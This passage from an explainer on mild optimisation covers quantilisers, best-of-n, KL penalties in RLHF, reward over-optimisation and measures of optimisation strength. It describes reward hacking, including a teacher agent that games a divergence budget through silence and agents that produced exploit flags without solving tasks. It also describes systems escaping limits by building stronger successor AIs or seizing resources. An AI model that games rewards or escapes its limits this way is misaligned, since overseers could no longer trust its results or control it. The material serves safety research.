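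Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on hidden costs as a 1 per cent quantiliser, but it scores slightly lower on the proxy, as Taylor's optimality result implies. Its answers are on average at the 99th percentile of the model's usual output, compared with the 99.5th for the quantiliser.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) examines what goes wrong when N is large. A reward model may be accurate for typical answers but overrate unusual ones, and a larger N makes the system more likely to find an overrated answer. The proposed remedy, pessimism, is a penalty that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, which makes the corrected score less likely to exceed the true one. The researchers trained the penalty only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics and general reasoning tasks.

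Pessimism could let developers use a larger N with less reward hacking, provided the penalty falls on the answers that the reward model overrates. An answer that looks typical but contains a subtle flaw might escape the penalty. The factor-of-N limit on hidden costs still applies to that answer, but when N is large the limit may allow more harm than anyone would accept.

Developers could avoid generating many samples each time by training a new model to imitate the selected answers. If they then used the new model as the base distribution for another round, the limits would multiply, so two rounds at 10 per cent could make a harmful answer 100 times as likely as under the original model, and three rounds 1,000 times. To keep the original guarantee, developers would have to measure every round against the original model, as they often do in reinforcement learning when they penalise a model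 for straying from its starting point.

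## Penalties for straying from the original model in language-model training

Penalising a model for straying from its starting point is the form of mild optimisation developers have used most. It became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

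The reward model is a proxy objective, usually trained only on answers like those the original model writes. The penalty keeps the new model's answers close to these, where the reward model's scores are most likely to be right. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), researchers first proposed the penalty in 2017 for a different purpose, to stop a model from losing what it had learned before reinforcement learning.

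### The objective and its solution

For each prompt, developers look for the model π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer from the new model, r(y) is its reward, π₀ is the original model, and β is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is an average over the new model's answers:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural, and it is zero if the two models are identical. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so developers can apply the penalty to each token and add the reward at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If the new model gives a token a probability of 50 per cent and the original gave it 10 per cent, choosing that token adds log 5, or about 1.6 nats, to the penalty.

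The objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, write as

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same formula by treating the original model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence.

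The weight β is the amount of reward deducted for each nat of divergence from the original model. If one answer scores β more than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 2.7. If a patient asks whether a herbal remedy will cure arthritis, and the reward model greatly overrates a false promise, training can therefore make that promise much more likely despite the penalty.

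| Answer | Reward | Original model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and accurate | 1 | 90% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 3.8% |
| Detailed and accurate | 2 | 9.9% | 15.2% | 20.4% | 3.1% |
| False promise of a cure | 6 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11.3% | 93.1% |

A large β leaves the model almost unchanged, and a very small one turns it into a maximiser. The change can be abrupt, as when halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of answers that make the false promise from about one in nine to more than nine in ten. A 1 per cent quantiliser based on the same original model would make the false promise 10 per cent of the time.

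If the original model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, that probability stays at zero. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token some probability, so a bizarre answer is extremely unlikely rather than impossible. A large enough reward can still make it common.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers, optimises without retraining the model. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability of each result, assuming that no two answers have the same score. Let p be the original probability of answer y, and b the probability that the original model writes something with a lower score. The system returns y if all n samples score no higher than y and at least one of them is y:

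P(y) = (b + p)ⁿ − bⁿ

This can be factored as

P(y) = p × [(b + p)ⁿ⁻¹ + (b + p)ⁿ⁻²b + … + bⁿ⁻¹]

The bracket contains n terms, none greater than 1, so P(y) ≤ n × p. This is the n-fold limit that best-of-n shares with a quantiliser.

With n = 16, the system in the example would give the brief answer 18.5 per cent of the time, the detailed one 79.9 per cent and the false promise 1.6 per cent. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so the size of the reward model's mistake makes no difference. A false promise with a reward of 6 million would be no more likely than one with a reward of 6.

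Researchers had long used a formula for the divergence of best-of-n from the original model. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is really an upper limit:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. The true divergence is lower when the same answers are often repeated, and in the arthritis example it is about 1.4 nats. If the original model had only two equally likely answers, the divergence could not exceed 0.69 nats for any n.

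### Why an average is a weaker guarantee

The arthritis example also shows that the divergence can be misleading. The trained model with β = 1 is only about 0.5 nats from the original, roughly a third as far as best-of-16, yet it makes the false promise seven times as often.

The gap can be far larger for very rare actions. Suppose the original model would take some disastrous action once in a billion times. A new model takes it 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is

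0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 ≈ 0.15 nats

The action is ten million times as likely as under the original model, but it adds little to the average because the model takes it only 1 per cent of the time and the logarithm of ten million is only about 16. Best-of-16 may be more than ten times as far from the original by this measure, but it would take the same action at most 16 times in a billion.

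A limit on how much more likely any answer can become also limits the divergence, which is an average over answers. If no answer becomes more than 16 times as likely, the divergence cannot exceed log 16, or 2.77 nats. But a small divergence can still allow a single answer to become far more likely. It does prevent the new model from usually taking an action that was very unlikely under the original, since making a one-in-a-billion action certain would produce a divergence of 20.7 nats. This helps prevent routine rudeness or incoherence, but is much less useful against an act that needs to happen only once to do harm.

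### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when raising a proxy score makes the true result worse. Measuring it with people would require them to judge a great many answers, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

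The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times what it was at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gradually and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it also fit results for n up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats.

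Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

If a proxy were true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimising it would keep improving true quality, but more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore think most of the fall in true quality comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may usually be better in that data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the language model keeps adding words after they stop helping.

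In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score. Its effect was like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning diverged much further from the original model than best-of-n did to achieve a similar amount of optimisation, so a limit on divergence that suits one method may be far too strict or too loose for the other.

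The gold model gave the researchers a ground truth that was easy to measure, but human judges may prefer an answer that only looks good, and the experiment left out this source of error. Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), it also appears when developers train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that in these methods β still sets the balance between learning the preferences and staying close to the original model.

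### Rare, very large errors

How well the penalty works depends on how often the reward model makes extreme mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true value plus error and compare two kinds of error. When errors are light-tailed, their probability falls very quickly with size, as in a bell curve. When they are heavy-tailed, it falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so a huge error remains a realistic possibility.

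If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then provably some new model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original. It does this by giving a few hugely overrated answers slightly more often. The table shows two ways to add at least 10 to the average reward when the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t².

| Size of error | Original chance | New chance | Cost |
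|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | About 0.08 nats |
| Over 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | About 0.00015 nats |

The gain comes entirely from error. The rest of the time, the new model behaves like the original, so the true value of its answers hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But they prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the best model's true value grows without limit as the penalty weight shrinks.

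Heavy tails are also a problem for systems that pick at random from the answers above a threshold, like the satisficers and quantilisers discussed earlier. Under somewhat stronger conditions, raising the threshold eventually selects almost entirely for error, and the average true value falls back to the original model's. The limit on hidden costs would still hold, but the system would give up some safety for no benefit.

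The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training would produce them. During training, a model learns from sampled answers, and an answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing would probably never be sampled. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used the models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model. One set of scores was ambiguous, but overall the rewards looked light-tailed.

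They then searched for text that the larger reward model overrated. The best example they found was so unlikely that using it 1 per cent of the time would have added 13.35 nats of divergence from the original model and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This result is reassuring about this kind of attack on that reward model. But the researchers doubt that errors are independent of quality, and they expect later reward sources could have heavier tails. Developers can rule out the problem by capping the reward for any single answer.

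### Staying close to an imperfect imitator

The penalty also depends on the original model being safe. Language models learn to imitate human text, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a system kept close to such a model may still behave unlike the people the model imitates. Two of them, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, had earlier worked on BoMAI.

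An imitator may give some probability to things that people never do, which is also a risk for quantilisers. A new model that copies such an imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

A capable agent could make this much worse by waiting for a situation that the imitator has never seen. Suppose the training data include no total power cut. The data then fit both "people carry on as usual" and "people carry on as usual until the first total power cut, then do whatever earns the most reward". A careful imitator should assign the second account a lower probability because it takes longer to describe, but it cannot rule it out. If the extra description takes 20 bits, the imitator assigns that account a probability of about one in a million.

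An agent that switches to maximising reward during the power cut therefore incurs a penalty of about 14 nats, most of it at the start. Once the agent has taken a few strange actions, the imitator predicts more of them, so the agent can continue with almost no further penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version in which the total penalty depends on, among other things, how simple the objective and the new situation are, but not on how long the agent continues. More training data helps very slowly, because there is nearly always some simple event that has not happened yet.

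The theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation, and nobody can build one. To test whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers used Mixtral, an open language model, to play a student, and trained an agent based on the same model to play a teacher. The agent earned more reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be more positive. The researchers found an ordinary penalty hard to tune because it either stopped the agent from learning or became too small to matter once the agent found a high-scoring strategy. They instead gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for straying from the original model over each 256-token conversation.

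With 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then replied with an empty message, which counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats, but after them the original model gave silence a high probability, so further empty messages used little more. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only part of the time. Comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo picked the original model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 84.7 per cent of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7 per cent of the time.

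A divergence of 10 nats roughly corresponds to making a pattern 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the agent's behaviour probably differed more from people's than from the imitator's. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the silences were at least as frequent. Developers who look only at the average divergence per token could miss this, since that average falls as the conversation gets longer.

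The agents were too weak, and the task too simple, to test the full argument. The theorem depends on reward-maximising behaviour being simple in itself, but silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment does show that an agent can use a modest budget to push a model into a pattern and leave it there.

The researchers propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found in any account of human behaviour it still considers plausible. If one account gives two actions 60 and 40 per cent, and another gives them 50 per cent each, the imitator gives them 50 and 40 per cent. It asks a person for help the remaining 10 per cent of the time. If the true account is among those it considers, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to do something, so an agent that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to human behaviour.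 Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### Reasoning and agent training since 2025

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used the penalty. Developers have since dropped it in much of the published work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The reward for these models often comes from a program that checks their answers, instead of a reward model. *A Comedy of Estimators* still describes the penalty as a key part of RLHF, but notes renewed debate about its role in training models to reason.

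*DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning, has no penalty in its objective for straying from the original model. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open family of language models, was also trained without the penalty, which its developers called common practice. They found that removing it allowed larger changes to the model without over-optimisation or unstable training. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) set the penalty's weight, β, to 0 for reasoning, and *DeepTool* (2026) did the same for models that use software tools. By October, *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had done so for agents that carry out tasks over many steps.

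*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) summarises the reasons for omitting the penalty when training on checkable rewards. Such training has worked at large scale without it, and a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason well. A program that compares a number with the correct answer is also harder to fool than a reward model that predicts what people will like.

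Other projects have kept the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrected its estimate of the divergence and varied the penalty's strength by subject, finding that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which trains agents to avoid unnecessary tool use, includes the penalty in its objective. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty made long training runs more stable and kept the model's answers varied. According to that paper, the case for removing it applies mainly to models that haven't already been trained on examples of good answers.

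In that work, the penalty eventually became so large that the model stopped improving, so the researchers periodically replaced the original model with a recent copy of the one being trained. This lets the model keep improving, but the penalty then limits only its distance from the latest copy, and changes can build up as they do over repeated rounds of quantilising.

Most of these methods still limit how far the model can move in one step. DAPO uses clipping, which takes the ratio of each token's probability to its probability under a recent version of the model and removes the reward for pushing that ratio outside a set range. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that the divergence of each update is small as long as the ratios stay within the range. The changes can still add up over many updates. If a token's probability could rise by 20 per cent each time, 100 updates could take it from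 one in a billion to about 8 per cent.

Clipping may still reduce over-optimisation in practice. Gao and colleagues used a similar limit on each update and thought it led to less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though they did not know why.

The developers of DeepSeek-V4, a later model, use KL divergence to bring it closer to teacher models rather than to hold it near its starting point. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), they measure how far its predictions are from the teachers' and train it to match them.

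These examples show that developers who publish their methods often remove the penalty when they trust the reward, but companies that keep their training secret may do otherwise. How far that trust is justified depends on the checker. A program that checks a final number leaves little to exploit, but a test of an agent's work on a computer may leave a great deal. For example, the agents that OpenAI ran on ExploitGym found ways to produce flags without solving the tasks.

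### Newer ways to limit over-optimisation

Some newer methods replace KL divergence with a measure that reacts more strongly to rare actions. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes a version that adds a chi-squared penalty. It is based on the average of the probability ratio itself, without the logarithm:

χ² = ½ × (E[π(y) / π₀(y)] − 1)

For the action that rose from one in a billion to 1 per cent, the KL divergence is 0.15 and this penalty is about 50,000. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) reports 2025 work in which mixing the two penalties reduced over-optimisation and made training more robust than KL alone. This penalty is still an average, so a sufficiently rare action can become much more likely while adding little to it, but the action has to be far rarer than with KL alone.

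The simplest safeguard for best-of-n is to stop at the right n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the point where more selection starts to reduce true quality. Finding that point requires some evidence of true quality, which is hardest to get for the tasks where people most need a proxy. In the paper's experiments, hedging significantly outperformed ordinary best-of-n and needed little extra computation. The paper also proposes Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples and, for evenly spread rewards, comes very close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

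Other methods try to repair the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not fix the proxy. The paper's method instead adds a correction to the reward in case the proxy is wrong. *IR³* (2026) separates a learned reward into a part that reflects good answers and a part that the model has been exploiting. Developers can then train on the good part alone, subtract the exploited part, or set a ceiling on the exploited part and raise the penalty whenever the model exceeds it. All three options depend on identifying the exploited part correctly.

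The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers need to limit both the model's drift and the errors in its reward. The arthritis example illustrates why. With β at 0.5, correcting the false promise's reward from 6 to 3 would cut its probability from 93 per cent to about 3 per cent, although the false promise would still have the highest score. If developers then reduced β to 0.1, the remaining error would be enough to raise that probability to more than 99 per cent.

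## How weak an optimiser should be, and how to measure it

Satisficers, quantilisers and penalised language models all have a setting that controls how hard they optimise, and someone has to choose its value. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues described it as an open problem to formally model a system that would "try as hard as necessary but no harder". Developers had makeshift methods, such as stopping training early to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. But Taylor and colleagues knew of no attempt to penalise a system for optimising too much, and it was not clear how to measure that.

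Researchers have since proved what some of these settings guarantee under particular assumptions, as Carey did for quantilisers. But *Defining optimization*, a web page by researchers who study the theory of agents, reports that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. One difficulty is that you can call any series of events perfectly optimised if you define the goal as exactly what happened.

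### Strength in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that needs two things: a ranking of the possible outcomes, and the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimising. The strength of the optimisation is then

bits = log₂(1 / probability of an outcome at least this good)

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possibilities shows 10 bits of optimisation, and each extra bit halves that fraction. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes shows 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

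The number of bits depends on which possibilities we count. Suppose a painting system produces the best of 1,024 possible paint jobs, which counts as 10 bits of optimisation. If we also count 1,047,552 worse outcomes, in which the car ends up dented or unpainted, the same job is the best of 1,048,576 and counts as 20 bits, even though the system has not optimised any harder. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that deciding what would have happened by default is essentially the whole problem.

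The measure also leaves out the resources spent. A painter who makes 1,024 random attempts and keeps the best one shows about as many bits of optimisation as a painter who gets the same result on the first try. The reader who raised the problem of defaults also imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as far more optimisation. Yudkowsky treats effort separately and reserves "intelligence" for optimisation that is efficient across many subjects.

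A limit on bits could therefore miss the behaviour that mild optimisation is supposed to prevent. If the only outcomes are "pink" and "not pink", and the car had a 90 per cent chance of ending up pink anyway, a pink car shows just 0.15 bits, even if the system seized a paint factory to make sure. Ranking plans instead of outcomes corrects this. In the earlier table of human-like plans, seizing the factory was in the top 0.01 per cent, which is about 13 bits.

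Bits also add up over independent choices. A 10 per cent quantiliser applies at least 3.3 bits of selection at each step. Over the ten steps that disabled a safety system in the earlier example, that adds up to 33 bits, which corresponds to the ten-billion-fold increase in risk.

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so second place scores the same whether it is almost as good as first or barely better than third. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to account for the size of the differences, but fails because adding one terrible outcome to the list, even one that never happens, can reduce the measured strength almost to zero. Follow-up work listed six properties that a measure based on utility might reasonably have, such as rising whenever expected utility rises, and proved that any measure with all six is just expected utility on a different scale. A separate measure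 of strength must therefore lack at least one of these properties.

### Strength as persistence

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting conditions to a much smaller set of target conditions, and keeps doing so when disturbed. This definition concerns how a system reaches its target instead of how unlikely the target was. One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still reaches the same answer. Moving billiard balls are not an optimising system, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest.

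Under Flint's definition, a system optimises more strongly the more kinds of disturbance it can overcome. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any side, but a barrier will stop it. If the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over the barrier. The definition excludes bottle caps, because water that spills doesn't go back into the bottle. A measure based on improbability could count a cap as an optimiser, since the cap keeps water in a small space that it might otherwise leave.

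Persistence captures what people fear from a maximiser better than improbability does. A useful and safe painting system would find another brush if someone moved its brush, but would stay off if someone switched it off. A maximiser would try to overcome both disturbances. Designers would therefore need to specify which disturbances the system should overcome, and they couldn't use a total score for persistence to check whether it overcomes the right ones. Flint's definition doesn't provide such a score, nor does it specify how much smaller the target has to be than the range of starting conditions.

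### Limiting output and limiting optimisation

According to one argument linking mild optimisation to boxing, a quantiliser performs about as well as a maximiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a fixed number of bits. That limit is 6.6 bits when q is 1 per cent and about 30 bits when q is one in a billion.

The argument treats each strategy as a computer program. It assumes a base distribution that favours short programs, so a given n-bit program has a probability of roughly 1 in 2ⁿ.

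1. The quantiliser does at least as well as the maximiser. Take the best strategy that fits into n bits. It makes up about 1/2ⁿ of the base distribution by itself. If q is no larger than this, the quantiliser fills its whole share before it reaches anything worse, so every strategy it keeps is at least as good.
2. The maximiser does at least as well as the quantiliser. A fixed program can generate a long numbered list of strategies that resemble random draws from the base distribution. About one in 100 will be in the top 1 per cent. The maximiser can output the number of a good one, with an instruction to generate the list and carry out that entry. Seven bits are enough to number 128 entries, which include a top-1-per-cent strategy about 72 per cent of the time. Nine bits cover 512 entries and raise this to more than 99 per cent.

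The instruction in the second half takes the same number of bits whatever the value of q, and it could easily be much longer than 6.6 bits. The result is therefore more informative for a very small q than for a q of 1 per cent.

A critic of quantilisers concludes that they are a failure, because alignment researchers had already judged limiting an AI system's output to be an unsatisfactory way to control it. But the proof compares only the two systems' scores and leaves out how much harm the base distribution does, which a quantiliser's safety depends on.

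Suppose that one human-like plan in 100 would complete a task and one in a million would be catastrophic. A 1 per cent quantiliser would choose a catastrophic plan at most one time in 10,000. Now suppose the base distribution consists of random programs, of which one in 2⁴⁰ would complete the task and one in 2⁴² would be catastrophic. The quantiliser would need a q of about one in 2⁴⁰, and its risk of catastrophe could be as high as one in four. This bound is higher, even though catastrophic plans are much rarer, because the share of useful plans has fallen by a far larger factor.

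The comparison also suggests a way to make limited output safer. If a maximiser's seven bits can only pick one of 128 plans freshly drawn from human behaviour, the system is doing best-of-128 sampling, so any hidden harm is at most 128 times as likely as with a person. If the bits can instead trigger any of 128 unchecked programs, there is no such limit. Safety depends on what the possible answers do as well as on how many there are, as with the low-bandwidth oracle.

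The critic's argument is stronger when q is smaller, because a quantiliser with a q of one in a billion could often choose to write a program that optimises hard, even if people rarely write one.

### Setting q from the quality of the objective

Designers could choose q by trial and error, but Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why tests at low optimisation strength may be falsely reassuring. An adversary that wants to exploit the system has reason to wait until the tests are over. Harmful behaviour that comes from the system's own optimisation may also appear only once that optimisation is strong enough. Everitt and colleagues left open the question of when a quantilising agent could adjust its own threshold as it learned.

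Another proposal sets q according to how accurate the learned objective is. Designers first test the objective on ordinary plans that they did not use in training, and obtain an upper limit k on its average error. By the same reasoning as for hidden costs, the average error on the quantiliser's choices is at most k/q. The designers then choose the q that gives the highest guaranteed result:

guaranteed true score = average proxy score − k/q

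Suppose the proxy scores of ordinary plans are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The plans in the top fraction q then have an average score of 100 − 50q, and the best q is √(k/50).

| Limit on average error (k) | Best q | Optimisation strength | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 1.2 bits | 55 |
| 1 | 14% | 2.8 bits | 86 |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 4.5 bits | 96 |

A more accurate objective allows stronger optimisation, but only slowly. In this example, reducing the error a hundredfold makes q ten times smaller.

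The full version of the proposal gives each plan a range of possible true values instead of a single proxy score. The best rule is then often a quantiliser, but it sometimes leaves out the highest-ranked plans because their estimated values are too uncertain.

In practice, k may be much too high or much too low. Mathematical limits on a model's error are often loose. For one network that reads handwritten digits, the proven upper limit on the error rate was about 16 per cent, but the actual rate was about 1.8 per cent. In the example above, an estimate nine times too high would make q three times larger than necessary and cost the system some performance.

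An estimate that is too low is more dangerous. Suppose one ordinary plan in 10,000 is catastrophic and the objective rates it highly. On a scale from 0 to 100, which treats a catastrophe as at most 100 points worse than a perfect result, such plans add at most 0.01 to the average error and would hardly change q. If the designers instead count a catastrophe as a loss of a million points, the same plans add 100 to the average error, and no value of q gives a useful guarantee. The designers would probably not know this, because a test of 1,000 plans has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no catastrophic plan.

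Another objection is that the proposal may not work for long tasks. The system would build a plan step by step and evaluate steps together when their effects depend on one another, which would prevent ten harmless steps from adding up to a disaster. But one reader doubts that real plans often divide into independent parts. If most of the steps interact, the system has to consider the whole plan at once, which is impractical for a long task.

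Developers may also be tempted to lower q past the limit, because each small reduction seems to improve the results and do little damage. They may not discover that they have gone too far until something goes wrong. The proposal's defenders reply that a q derived from measured error is less arbitrary than one chosen by hand, so developers should be less inclined to change it. That gives a careful developer a reason to stop, but a developer losing customers to a less careful competitor could still lower q further.

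### Counting the work of other optimisers

A system may do very little optimising itself and leave the rest to another system. Arbital says a system told to paint a car should not count as mild if it builds a second AI that optimises hard, even if building it took hardly any effort. Building an AI at least as mild as itself might be acceptable. Arbital compares the system to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and starts building an AI because that is easier than doing the work.

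Arbital would apply the same rule to any other optimisers that the system deliberately creates, inside itself or in its surroundings. Otherwise a system could pass a test of mildness while starting a process that optimises hard. Even a thermostat forces part of the world into a particular state, so a rule that ignored what the system left running could miss a lot of optimisation.

Measuring only the system's output can miss powerful optimisation, because a short program can start a powerful optimiser. Measuring the final outcome would catch more, because a galaxy full of pink cars is extremely unlikely by default, however it came about. But then someone has to predict the outcome before the system acts and decide how much of the optimisation to attribute to the system. In Yudkowsky's example, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did their work once, while the machine has to find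 good moves in every game. If each of 100 games shows 10 bits of optimisation, it is unclear whether the programmers should get credit for all 1,000 bits or only for writing one program.

Counting all outside help would be too strict. A painting system that pays a body shop relies on the skill of the painters and of the chemists who developed the paint. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone instead of designing one. If mildness ruled out buying such help, a mild system could hardly do anything.

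A quantiliser avoids the problem of assigning credit by looking at how unusual the plan is. In the car example, paying a body shop was a fairly common plan, so a quantiliser can choose it without strong selection, however skilled the painters are. It would rarely build a new AI to do the painting, as long as people rarely do that.

Flint avoids this problem differently, by treating everything involved as one system. A painting AI and the second AI it builds would together form a system that keeps returning to its target despite interference. This would show designers that something dangerous was happening, but they would still need a rule that stopped the first AI from building the second.

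Taylor and colleagues think solving this problem would make mild optimisation much simpler. If designers could be sure that a system would not modify itself or use outside computing power, they could adjust its abilities until its results were just good enough. Without that assurance, a deliberately limited system could escape its limits by acquiring more resources and begin to maximise.

### How much strength useful work needs

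An ordinary paint job needs almost no optimisation, because most human attempts already succeed. Matching the top 1 per cent of human plans takes 6.6 bits of optimisation. In the earlier Parkinson's example, one human-like research plan in a billion would succeed, so finding the treatment takes about 30 bits.

How much optimisation a task needs depends on the base distribution as well as the task. If a model trained on the work of leading researchers produced a successful plan once in 1,000 attempts, about 10 bits of optimisation would be enough. Better imitation of good work could therefore reduce the need for optimisation. Any gain in safety would depend on whether the new base distribution also contained fewer harmful plans for each useful one. A model with enough medical knowledge to produce treatments more often may also produce dangerous plans more often.

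In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind judged that limiting optimisation uniformly would reduce performance significantly, and did not expect the safety benefit to be worth the loss. It suggested instead shortening the period over which a system plans, as MONA does, or making the system cautious only about actions whose consequences are uncertain. With this selective caution, a painting system could work as efficiently as possible on an ordinary driveway and hold back only if it considered something unfamiliar, such as taking over a factory.

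*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this idea. Its agent maximises expected reward almost all the time. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a large negative reward, −L, is also possible. Long experience of good rewards convinces it that −L is very unlikely in familiar conditions, but it cannot be as confident about anything new.

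Suppose L is 100 and the agent earns a steady 0.9. A new scheme might raise this to the maximum of 1 for ever, but it has some chance of bringing −100 for ever instead. The scheme is worth trying only if that chance is below about 0.1 per cent, because the agent can gain only 0.1 and could lose 100.9. If the agent thought the worst possible reward was 0, it would accept a risk of almost 10 per cent.

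The agent also hands control to a mentor (a person or trusted AI) whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. With the same figures, this happens when even the best plan has about a 2 per cent chance of earning −100 from then on. In the earlier argument about imitators, the first total power cut gave an agent an opportunity to misbehave. For this agent, it could instead be a reason to ask for help. The mentor has to know a safe action, but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

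Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that if a sufficiently short program can recognise a kind of event, the agent will not cause an event of that kind while maximising unless one has already happened under a mentor's control. The second result would cover many simple disasters, but not harm too complicated for a short program to recognise, or actions a mentor has already taken. Ebtekar and Cohen leave the problem of unsafe successor agents to future work.

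Nobody could build this agent as described, because it considers every computable model of the world. It could also need a great deal of help from its mentors, because it hands over to them at random times, to learn from them, as well as when its predictions are worrying. Suppose it gives each step's reward 1 per cent less weight than the previous step's. Under the schedule used in the proof, a random handover at around the millionth step would last about 230 steps, and the next would start about 100 steps later on average, so the mentors would still be in control about 70 per cent of the time. By the trillionth step, this would fall to about 4 per cent.

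A practical version would need to recognise unfamiliar situations reliably. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that language models report their own uncertainty inconsistently, although researchers have had promising results from training them to express it and from examining their internal activity. An overconfident system would keep optimising at full strength in the unfamiliar situations where the limit was supposed to apply.

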